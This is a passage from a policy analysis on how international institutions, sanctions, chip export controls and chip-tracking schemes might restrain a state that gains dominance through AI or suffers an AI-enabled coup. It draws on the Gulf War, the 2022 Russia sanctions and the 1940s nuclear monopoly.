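Iraq's army had openly crossed Kuwait's border, so the Council's members did not have to argue about what had happened. Kuwait's ambassador wrote to the Council on the first day of the invasion. All five permanent members voted for Resolution 660, including the Soviet Union, which had long supplied Iraq with weapons. In Resolution 661, the Council found that Iraq had usurped the authority of Kuwait's legitimate government and set out to restore that government.

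Resolution 678 allowed countries cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means", which every Council member understood to include a military attack. Cuba and Yemen voted against it. China abstained, which does not count as a veto, so the resolution passed.

The embargo did not persuade Iraq to leave. An American-led coalition spent the autumn moving troops to the Gulf. It began bombing on 17 January 1991 and drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February, almost seven months after the invasion.

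Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days, long before any Security Council measure could take effect. The delay did not save Iraq, because the coalition's forces in the Gulf grew stronger each month and Iraq's did not. A state with rapidly improving AI could instead gain strength faster than a coalition opposing it, and seven months of preparation might then leave the coalition further behind than when it started.

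### Ukraine: a veto and a detour

| Date | Event | Votes for, against and abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | Russia begins its full-scale invasion | |
| 25 February | Russia vetoes a Council demand that it withdraw | 11–1–3 |
| 27 February | The Council calls an emergency session of the General Assembly (Resolution 2623) | 11–1–3 |
| 28 February | The emergency session opens | |
| 2 March | The Assembly demands that Russia withdraw | 141–5–35 |

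China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained in both Council votes. Russia held the Council's presidency that month, so its ambassador chaired the meeting at which he vetoed the demand, as UN News' *Russia blocks Security Council action on Ukraine* (2022) recorded. The Republic of Lithuania (2022), speaking for the three Baltic states, argued that Article 27(3) had obliged Russia to abstain. Even if Lithuania was right, the rule would not have stopped Russia from vetoing sanctions or force, because it covers only decisions on peaceful settlement.

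The emergency session was possible because of "Uniting for Peace", a resolution the General Assembly adopted in 1950, when the permanent members were divided over the Korean War. If disagreement among them stops the Council from acting on a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, the Assembly takes up the matter immediately and can recommend collective measures. It can meet within 24 hours if nine Council members or a majority of UN members request it. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) explains that a referral by the Council counts as procedural, so Russia could vote against it but not veto it. The Council had last made such a referral in 1982. The Council's meeting on 27 February took 55 minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Calls Emergency Special Session of General Assembly on Ukraine Crisis* (2022). Russia objected that bypassing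 its veto undermined the Charter.

The Uniting for Peace procedure lets the General Assembly act faster and with more publicity, but it gives the Assembly no new powers. United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) describes it as one of several ways the Assembly can use powers it already has. In March 2014, the Assembly voted on Ukraine without the procedure, 12 days after Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. In 2022, when the procedure was used, the vote came five days after Russia's veto.

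The Assembly usually lets the Council go first. In 34 of the 46 crises that Gaston and colleagues examined, the Assembly acted after a veto or when a permanent member was clearly going to block a resolution. It seemed to take the lead in only five. Article 12 of the Charter encourages this by barring the Assembly from making recommendations on a crisis while the Council is dealing with it, although the two bodies have often passed resolutions on the same conflict. Governments responding to a fast-moving coup could save days by having a draft resolution and a list of willing sponsors ready for the Assembly before the Council votes.

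### The veto and nuclear weapons

Russia had a Security Council veto and nuclear weapons in 2022, while Iraq had neither in 1990. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, also have both.

A veto can stop the Council from ordering sanctions or authorising force, but other countries may still defend the victim of an invasion, because the Charter allows collective self-defence without the Council's permission. Foreign armies could lawfully have fought beside Ukraine's from the first day of the invasion.

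Nuclear weapons were the main reason other states did not send troops to fight Russia. On 27 February 2022, the day the Council referred the war to the General Assembly, President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on alert. At the Council meeting, Brazil's ambassador warned that even sanctions and cyberattacks could increase the risk of a direct clash between Russia and NATO. The American ambassador announced $350 million in aid, including military aid, but no troops. Abolishing the veto would therefore have allowed a worldwide embargo on Russia, but nuclear weapons would still have deterred other states from invading to enforce it, leaving Russia less vulnerable than Iraq had been.

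The same limit would apply if plotters took over a nuclear-armed state. An outside force invited by the lawful president could still face nuclear weapons under the plotters' control. Outsiders would also have to avoid any action that the plotters or an automated warning system could mistake for the start of an attack.

A coup in a permanent member would also raise the question of who casts the country's vote, which did not come up over Ukraine. An ambassador loyal to the displaced government might refuse instructions from the new rulers, and the other members would have to decide whose representative to accept. Governments that quickly recognised the lawful leader would at least have a consistent basis for continuing to accept that ambassador. Quick recognition would not help against a self-coup in which the ambassador stayed loyal to the president.

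The Council would be more useful if the coup took place in a smaller country that bought its AI abroad. Perhaps within days, it could order every UN member to stop supplying the country with chips and AI services, as it ordered them to stop trading with Iraq in 1990. But any permanent member could veto the order, and either leading AI power might do so if it found the new rulers useful, for instance because they hosted its companies' data centres.

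Nuclear weapons could also protect countries that fall behind. A state that outgrew all others would still have to be careful with a nuclear-armed rival, however small the rival's economy. This gives nuclear-armed countries more time to respond than others. If supporters of the dominance doctrine are right that advanced AI could neutralise nuclear deterrents, this protection would end just as the leading state became strong enough to impose its will.

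### What a General Assembly vote can do

The Assembly cannot order anyone to do anything, but its votes have had effects.

UN General Assembly resolutions put a breach of law on record when the Security Council cannot. The Assembly's resolution of 2 March 2022 described Russia's invasion as aggression in violation of the Charter. Two weeks later, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, took note of the resolution when it ordered temporary measures to protect Ukraine, according to United Nations University's *11th Emergency Special Session* (2024). Russia kept fighting. Later Assembly resolutions suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council and recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe then set up.

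Countries can also use votes in the General Assembly to coordinate non-recognition. In October 2022 the Assembly condemned Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions by 143 votes to 5 and called on all countries not to recognise it. After a coup, a similar call might harm the new rulers more, because they would want other countries to accept their ambassadors, honour their contracts and give them access to the state's money abroad.

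General Assembly resolutions give political cover to countries that want to impose sanctions. In 1951 the Assembly asked all members to stop sending arms, petroleum and strategic goods to areas under Chinese and North Korean control, and created a body to monitor the embargo. It urged sanctions on South Africa from 1962, and United Nations University's *South Africa and Apartheid (1962–1993)* (2024) credits economic sanctions, including those the Assembly urged, with a pivotal role in ending apartheid, though this took three decades. The governments that imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022 did so on their own authority, but they could point to the 141 votes as evidence that countries outside the West shared their complaint.

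The Charter's voting rules would make it hard for a leading AI country to block such a recommendation by buying off other governments. The Assembly needs two thirds of the members voting to pass a recommendation on peace and security, and abstentions do not count as votes. To block one, the country would have to persuade more than half as many governments to vote against it as vote for it. Abstentions alone would make the result less impressive but would not block it.

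An Assembly vote alone cannot make a powerful state retreat. In 1956 the Assembly passed five resolutions on the Soviet intervention in Hungary, and the Soviet troops stayed. It criticised American interventions in Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989 after the United States had vetoed Council resolutions on them. Majorities can also shrink over time. In February 2025 a resolution backed by Ukraine and European countries passed by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions, and the United States voted against it. On the fourth anniversary of the invasion, the Assembly called for a ceasefire by 107 votes to 12, with 51 abstentions. The texts differed, so the totals are an imperfect measure of support for Ukraine, but a coalition should probably ask for its most demanding measures in the first weeks.

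The 1950 resolution includes armed force among the measures the Assembly can recommend. Johnson argues in *Uniting for Peace* (2014) that this provides no legal basis for force that lacks another justification, such as self-defence.

### Force against a state that has attacked nobody

Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against any state. The Council can authorise an exception, and countries can act in self-defence. They can also send troops at the request of a lawful government, as Nigeria did in Benin, because they are helping the state rather than attacking it. The request is easier to dispute if the leader who makes it has lost control of the country.

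If a country gains great power through AI without attacking anyone, self-defence is the only legal argument its rivals have for using force without the Council's approval or an invitation to intervene. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but lawyers have long disagreed about how early that right begins.

On the strictest reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence only once an attack has started. A state that waits to be hit might not survive, so other lawyers argue that the article's word "inherent" preserves an older right to strike first when an attack is imminent. They often cite the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American territory in 1837 because it was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, said Britain had to show a need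 for self-defence so immediate and overwhelming that it left no time to deliberate and no other option. In 2002 the US government claimed a broader right to act against grave threats even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Few other governments have accepted that claim.

Capability alone does not meet Webster's test. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a limit on how heavily a state may arm itself binds that state only if it has accepted the limit, for example in a treaty.

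The closest precedent is Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981. Israel argued that it had to act before Iraq could build a bomb. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and the General Assembly condemned it as a breach of the Charter and recommended that countries stop supplying Israel with arms (United Nations University, *Recommending sanctioning measures by SC or others*; Gaston and colleagues). By contrast, very few governments protested when Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, but their silence falls far short of establishing a general right to attack a rival for what it might later be able to do.

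The legal case for attacking an AI data centre would be weaker than the case for attacking a reactor suspected of producing material for bombs. The same chips may be used to design drugs, run a bank's software and plan cyberattacks, and an outsider cannot tell from the building's size what the government intends. If the danger is that a country's economy is growing too fast, there may be no planned attack to anticipate.

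The best argument for acting earlier is that the usual test assumes a state will still have time to defend itself once an attack is imminent. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might disable its rivals' defences before they noticed. When judging imminence, some government lawyers, including in the United States and Britain, already consider whether there would be a later opportunity to act. But they developed this approach mainly for armed groups planning attacks. To apply it to a rising power, a government would have to show hostile intent as well as growing strength. Otherwise each side in an AI race could claim this was its last chance to attack the other, and a mistaken claim could start a nuclear war.

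The 1986 judgment leaves states free to limit AI development by treaty. If the leading countries accepted such limits, along with inspections, their rivals could object to a specific breach instead of having to argue about capability. A breach would not give the rivals a right to attack, but they could suspend trade or their own obligations, as far as the treaty and general international law allowed. An order binding every country would still need a Council vote.

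## Economic sanctions: Russia in 2022 and the supply of AI chips

Governments can stop trading with another country, or freeze the money it keeps in their banks, without the Security Council's permission. On 26 February 2022, the day after Russia vetoed the resolution on Ukraine, six governments and the European Commission agreed to freeze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. They had already begun to cut off its supply of chips. No country makes advanced AI chips alone, so similar measures are the most obvious peaceful way to restrain a country that leads in AI.

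### Three months of planning and four days of decisions

Planning for sanctions began in November 2021, when Western intelligence found strong evidence that Russian troops were massing near Ukraine. President Joe Biden asked his Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, to draw up options. The Financial Times' *The New Era of Financial Warfare* (2022) describes how officials prepared the sanctions. Daleep Singh at the White House and Wally Adeyemo at the Treasury led the work in Washington. In Brussels, Björn Seibert, chief of staff to the European Commission's president, ran the work from her office because EU members had weakened earlier sanctions on Belarus by demanding exceptions for their own industries. Senior American officials spent 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls with the EU and its members.

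Most of this planning was about which Russian banks to cut off from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. Accounts differ on how ready the reserve freeze was. The Japan Times (2023) describes a closely held White House plan for it. *How America Wasted Its Most Powerful Economic Weapon* (2025), an essay from the American think tank CNAS, says nobody on either side of the Atlantic had vetted the idea thoroughly. Both accounts may be right if few officials knew of the plan.

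Events then moved quickly:

- **24 February:** Russia invaded. Within hours Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, sent Washington a written proposal to sanction the central bank, and her prime minister raised it with the other G7 leaders. That night Italy's prime minister, Mario Draghi, argued for it at an EU summit.
- **26 February:** Yellen hesitated, fearing that a freeze would push other countries away from the dollar. Draghi, a former central banker like her, persuaded her by phone. The United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Commission announced the decision that evening in a European Commission *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (2022).
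- **27 February:** Japan joined, as US Trade Monitor's *Western countries pledge sanctions related to SWIFT & Russia's Central Bank* (2022) noted, and the EU imposed its restrictions that night.
- **28 February:** The United States banned transactions with the Russian central bank, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022). British officials had worked through the weekend to finish their own measures before London's markets opened.

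The allies had detected the danger three months early, so they could use these four days to agree, decide and act. Russia's reserves were also an easy target, because about half of the more than $630 billion was in dollars, euros and pounds, and a government can order its banks to block an account immediately.

An AI-enabled coup might give much less warning than troops gathering on a border, because satellites cannot photograph a president's instructions to government AI systems.

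The freeze also relied on surprise. An EU official told the Financial Times that Moscow had reportedly started placing orders to move its money, so the rules had to be ready by Monday morning. This is a problem for any plan with a published trigger, since the target can prepare for it. Russia seems to have prepared by importing more chips. Its imports of the most sensitive components from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, according to Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) in the Kyiv School of Economics series *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*.

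The chip restrictions started on the day of the invasion. They covered semiconductors, computers, lasers and sensors, including many foreign products made with American equipment or software (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements Sweeping Restrictions on Exports to Russia*, 2022). The United States exempted countries that promised similar rules, which gave them a reason to join. It needed their help because only about 5 per cent of Russia's imports came from the United States, while about 50 per cent came from the EU and other members of the coalition, an American official said in the Taipei Times (2022). The coalition soon had 33 countries: the 27 EU members, Japan and five English-speaking allies. South Korea, which had imposed no sanctions over Crimea in 2014, decided on 28 February to restrict exports, according to the Japan Institute of International Affairs (2022). Taiwan,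 Singapore and Switzerland also took part.

### What the sanctions achieved

About €260 billion of Russia's reserves was still frozen in November 2026, of which about €210 billion was in the EU, mostly at the Belgian securities depository Euroclear, according to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026). The rouble fell sharply at first but recovered much of the loss within five weeks. The freeze did not do more partly because Russia could still sell oil and gas. The United States licensed certain energy transactions with the central bank on the same day that it banned the rest.

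Export controls had a large effect at first. Alan Estevez, the American official then in charge of them, told the Senate that the value of the world's chip exports to Russia was 74 per cent lower in March to May 2022 than in the same months of 2021. Goods then began arriving by other routes. In 2023 Russia imported $12.5 billion of high-priority military components, only 2 per cent less than before the war, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Using the Financial System to Enforce Export Controls*. Mainland China supplied 56 per cent of these goods, Hong Kong 19 per cent, Turkey 6 per cent and the United Arab Emirates 4 per cent. Companies based in the sanctioning countries owned the brands of 40 per cent of the goods.

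Risinger and colleagues are more positive, finding that imports of critical components fell by more than half for an extended period and have not returned to their pre-war level. They rely on exports reported by other countries, which miss some of the trade, so the real decline was probably smaller. However, higher prices could have hidden part of the decline, because Russia may have been spending as much as before on fewer goods. A Bank of Finland study reported by The Moscow Times (2025) found that Chinese prices for controlled goods rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for other buyers. In a later edition of the tracker, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) estimate that by 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid.

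Pressure on third countries sometimes worked very fast. Russia's monthly imports of certain electronics from India rose from at most $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that they could face sanctions themselves, and by September these imports had fallen to $7 million. Hong Kong's government, by contrast, enforces only UN sanctions. StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) counted 55 companies there that shipped critical goods to Russia between 2024 and February 2025.

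More than four years after the invasion, Russia was still fighting. The KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) describes a stagnating economy and a budget deficit of $74 billion in the first half of 2026. The institute is Ukrainian and favours tougher sanctions, but even by its account the damage has taken years to build up.

### Who controls the supply of AI chips

A freeze would hardly hurt the United States, which issues the dollar and does not depend on reserves in foreign banks. China is more exposed, with more than $3 trillion in reserves, much of it in Western currencies. After a coup in either country, a freeze could at least keep the plotters from using the state's foreign accounts. The United States froze Kuwait's assets on the day Iraq invaded to keep them out of Iraqi hands.

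Chips offer more leverage, because production crosses so many borders. These were the main suppliers as of late 2026:

| Step | Main companies | Countries in control |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google; Huawei in China | United States, China |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML | Netherlands, with optics and lasers from Germany and light sources from the United States |
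| Fabrication | TSMC; also Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC | Taiwan, then South Korea, the United States and China |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging, which joins processors and memory | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, with materials from Japan |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; Alibaba and Huawei in China | United States, China |

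Either Taiwan or South Korea could, acting alone, cut off much of the United States' supply of new AI chips, because an AI processor is useless without memory and packaging. An American government could seize TSMC's factories in Arizona, but the government would still need foreign memory, materials and spare parts.

The Netherlands has a stronger monopoly, but using it would take longer to have an effect. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. If it stopped deliveries, factories would keep producing with the machines they already had. Withholding parts and engineers would have an effect sooner, though probably still not within weeks. Japan could withhold the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use up continuously. How soon that had an effect would depend on how much the factories had in stock.

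Other countries have already used much of this leverage against China. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship extreme ultraviolet machines there, and the United States restricts sales of AI chips and memory. China has responded by building up its own suppliers, which are less advanced but harder to cut off. Further bans would take less away from China than a first embargo would take from the United States.

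### An embargo in numbers

Suppose the leading country has 100 units of compute and doubles its stock every year. After t years without an embargo it has

C(t) = 100 × 2ᵗ

After a month, it has about 106. A perfect embargo that begins today would keep it at 100. The table also includes a leaky embargo that stops only half of the new chips, roughly in line with the more favourable estimates for Russia.

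| Time since the embargo began | No embargo | Leaky embargo | Perfect embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 106 | 103 | 100 |
| 3 months | 119 | 109 | 100 |
| 6 months | 141 | 121 | 100 |
| 1 year | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 years | 400 | 250 | 100 |

An embargo slows the growth of a state's computing power but does not remove the chips already installed. A president who has already filled the ministries and the army with obedient AI systems needs no new chips to keep them running. The 6 per cent at stake over the weeks of a coup is unlikely to decide the outcome. An embargo might still sway officials and investors who are choosing sides.

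Cutting off a leader's chip supply would help a coalition more over several years. If the leader is stuck at 100 units of chips and the coalition starts with F units and doubles its stock every year, the coalition catches up after log₂(100/F) years, or two years if it starts with 25 units. This assumes that the coalition can keep building chips without the leader's designs and software, which would be hard if the leader were the United States. The leader could also get more out of the chips it has. If its researchers doubled the efficiency of their algorithms each year, 100 units would do the work of 200 a year later. In Sytsma's simulations for RAND, late restrictions rarely stopped a leader whose AI was improving itself.

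Host governments could act faster against compute that the leading country keeps abroad. American cloud companies, for example, run data centres in Europe, Asia and the Gulf. If 20 of the leader's 100 units were abroad, host governments could disconnect them within a day, and the leader would lose more compute than it would from three months of a perfect embargo. Disconnecting the data centres would also cut off local hospitals, banks and ministries that used them, so host governments would need a way to keep essential services running.

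### Chips that report their location or can be switched off

Outsiders could get around the main limit of an embargo if they could switch off chips that were already installed. The laws under discussion in 2026 are mostly meant for the more modest task of finding out where exported chips have gone.

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The department could choose from several mechanisms, including inspections and location signals. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which may give smugglers time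 to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

On 8 December 2026, congressional negotiators released an annual defence bill that included the act and two others on chip exports to China, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

Location signals would use timing. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded request that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server cannot exceed

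d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t the time for the round trip. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai. A slow answer proves little, because the connection may simply be poor, and a disconnected chip does not answer at all.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, finds such a system affordable and useful for generating leads, which inspectors would have to follow up. It also warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings. The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the act's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement the rules, according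 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster plans a further-reaching bill for 2027, which would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip and a check before the chip could connect. If each licence lasted 30 days, the issuing authority could stop the chips within a month by refusing renewals, which would be fast enough to matter in some coups.

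An American licensing law would presumably put an American body in charge of that switch, and CSET recommends that a third party certified by the US Commerce Department run the location servers. The United States could then act against usurpers in a smaller country that ran its government on American chips. But if the coup took place in the United States, the plotters would control the switch for everyone else's chips. The Chip Security Act would not help foreign governments monitor American data centres either, because it covers only exported chips.

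A shared switch might avoid this. Each licence could require digital signatures from, say, three of five governments, so that no single government could shut down the world's chips or keep its own running after the others had refused to sign. But the United States would have to accept a foreign veto over its data centres, and it has no obvious reason to agree while it leads. Chips already in use would need new firmware, if they could support such a check at all. Plotters who controlled the country that designs the chips might find engineers able to remove the check, and hackers who stole the signing keys could cause a worldwide outage.

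### Retaliation and dependence

A country is harder to sanction when it sells something that others need, as Russia does. In 2022 Europe was reluctant to cut Russian banks off from SWIFT without exceptions, because it had to pay for Russian energy. OMFIF's *Reserves freeze sends shivers through Moscow* (2022) suggests that this reluctance led the allies to freeze Russia's reserves instead. When the Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the United States waived sanctions on some Russian seaborne oil from mid-March to mid-June.

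EU sanctions also need the consent of all 27 members. In early 2026 Hungary and Slovakia held up a package for two months in a dispute over Russian oil, according to the KSE Institute. To pass the next one in July, the other members gave Greece an exemption for shipping Russian gas and dropped a ban on Russian fish. A leading AI country would have far more to offer a single wavering government than Russia does.

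The leading state could also do more harm than Russia could to governments that resisted. Oil importers can usually find another seller if they pay more. A tax office that runs on one company's cloud service and AI models may need months or years to replace them, and the leading state could order the company to withdraw them overnight. If the leading state were the United States, it could also threaten to cut foreign banks off from dollars, as it did in India, but this time to break an embargo rather than enforce one.

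Past cases give some idea of what retaliation looks like. The Russian central bank has sued Euroclear in Moscow for €200 billion, and in November 2026 it asked a Brussels court to seize documents from the company's headquarters, according to Kommersant's *ЦБ РФ требует изъять документы Euroclear из-за подозрений в сговоре с ЕС* (2026). In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which left carmakers short of cheap, simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

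Dependence on American military protection may be the hardest to escape. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have the most leverage over the American chip supply, and all of them rely on American forces or weapons for their defence. If Taiwan stopped shipping chips to the United States, it would risk losing the support that helps to deter a Chinese invasion. It would be reluctant to do so in the first week of a disputed presidency, when the lawful side might still win.

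These governments could reduce the risk by acting together and agreeing on what each would withhold, how they would compensate the worst-hit members and which cloud services they would share. They have no ready forum for such an agreement. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international body on exports of military and dual-use technology, includes Russia, as the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* notes. In August 2022 a witness before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2022), which advises Congress, recommended turning the coalition against Russia into a permanent export-control regime. But the United States supplied much of that coalition's intelligence, planning and financial power. A regime that could also act against the United States would have to do without that support, and Washington would probably regard even preparations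 for one as hostile.

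## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This is the closest precedent for one state suddenly holding a weapon that nobody else has. Other governments knew about the bomb from the start, because the United States had destroyed two Japanese cities with it, but in four years they never formed a coalition against the United States. The Soviet Union built its own bomb, and much of Western Europe sought American protection.

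### A monopoly of very few bombs

The American stockpile was tiny at first, according to the US Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993):

| Year | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 | 299 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, such as 32 for 1947 and 235 for 1949, but these also start low and rise steeply. The U.S. government kept the numbers secret, so other countries could not tell how weak the monopoly was.

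Most American officials overestimated how long the nuclear monopoly would last. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). But General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and precision industry. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Many policymakers were so sure of their lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

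### Two plans for controlling the bomb

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Acheson turned to a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the group's main technical expert. The group's work became the Department of State's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

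The consultants thought inspecting national nuclear programmes would not be enough. They proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could operate power stations under its licence. The authority would do its own weapons research, because inspectors who knew less than the governments they were watching might miss a threat.

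It would also spread its plants across several countries. If the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no government would have a great advantage over the others. The report contained nothing about punishing violators. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan at the UN. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, so he changed the plan. His version left mining and refining to private companies and added punishments that no country could veto. He presented the Baruch Plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different proposal.

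| Issue | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Survey each country's resources and set up controls, then destroy American bombs | Ban and destroy all bombs within three months, then consider controls |
| Who runs dangerous plants | The international authority | National governments |
| Punishment | "Immediate and certain", with no veto | Each country punishes violations under its own laws |
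| Security Council veto | Does not apply | Applies to all atomic matters |

Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining assets were American ignorance of how far its research had progressed and of how much uranium it had. Baruch's plan would make it give up both at the start, and the United States could then abandon the agreement and keep its bombs. Gromyko's plan would have the United States disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

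Baruch spent much of the summer arguing about the veto. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was a mistake, because a serious violation would end cooperation in the UN anyway. The other countries would then have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the Security Council's rules said.

The Soviet position softened slightly in the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's papers which show that his foreign minister proposed international inspections in November, and that Stalin agreed. This would probably not have led to a deal, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* adds that neither government seriously considered changing its main demands.

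At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted to endorse Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet nuclear plants were. American military planners had so little intelligence that they were struggling to find targets in the Soviet Union, so inspectors could have removed one of the main obstacles to an American attack. Countries negotiating over AI could face the same problem, because identifying their most important data centres to a rival would also show the rival what to attack.

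### Why other countries did not unite against the leader

The Soviet Union caught up partly by spying. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who worked on the American bomb, was passing information to Moscow before the first test in July 1945, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant. The Soviet secret police also printed 30,000 copies of a translation of the US government's published history of the project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, seven years before American war planners expected the monopoly to end.

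Western European governments had less to fear from American bombs than from the Soviet army, which still had 175 divisions after demobilising. In March 1948 Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence treaty and sought American support. That summer, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Britain allowed American heavy bombers to use its air bases. In April 1949 ten European countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty with the United States and Canada, creating NATO.

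The political scientist Stephen Walt later argued that states ally against whichever country most threatens them, which may not be the strongest. A powerful country across an ocean can seem less dangerous than a weaker one next door.

A coalition against a country leading in AI would face a serious obstacle if other states feared that country's rivals more. If the United States pulled far ahead, Taiwan, Japan and Poland might welcome its lead because they fear China or Russia. A coalition without Taiwan and Japan would lose much of its leverage over the chip supply. Governments that fear the United States more might likewise side with China.

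An illegitimate government in Washington would make American protection less reliable, but America's allies could not replace that protection in a few weeks. Many would probably wait to see whether the new rulers kept America's commitments, and the rulers could use that time to consolidate power.

Governments can accept the leading state's protection and still prepare for it to fail. Britain had been a junior partner in the American bomb project, but it restarted its own programme after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in 1952. An American ally today could build its own models and data centres, or share them with other allies, without openly opposing the United States.

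### The arguments for preventive war

Some people, including the American air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to use atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell also called for threatening war. A listener recalled him arguing in a speech that war between the two powers was inevitable and would be far more destructive once both had the bomb.

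Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack would violate American principles. The United States also had too few bombs to defeat the Soviets, who could have responded by overrunning Western Europe. Finally, officials who were overconfident that the monopoly would last saw no urgent need to fight for it.

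Better intelligence about the Soviet programme would have given American officials more time to prepare for a Soviet bomb, but it might also have persuaded them to attack. Early warning systems for AI could create a similar risk.

### Why a concession may not buy peace

The case for preventive war is an example of what political scientists call a commitment problem. James Fearon argued in 1995 that two states might fight even if both know that a peaceful deal would leave them better off, because a state growing stronger cannot easily promise not to use its future strength.

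Suppose a declining state and a rising state share something worth 1 in every period, such as territory or influence. If the declining state fights now, each state gets 0.4 per period from then on, and the war destroys the remaining 0.2. Both would prefer an equal split without a war.

From the next period on, the rising state will be strong enough to take everything. For now it can offer at most this period's whole prize, worth 1, so if the declining state waits, it gets at most 1 now and 0 afterwards.

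| Periods that matter to the declining state | Total from fighting now | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1 |

From three periods on, no concession today can secure peace, because the rising state has nothing more to offer now. It would have to bind itself to share the prize later. A reliable guarantee of at least 0.4 in every period would remove the declining state's reason to fight.

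The result depends on how damaging war is. If fighting a nuclear-armed rival were worth only 0.05 per period, the declining state would have to care about more than 20 periods before war became attractive.

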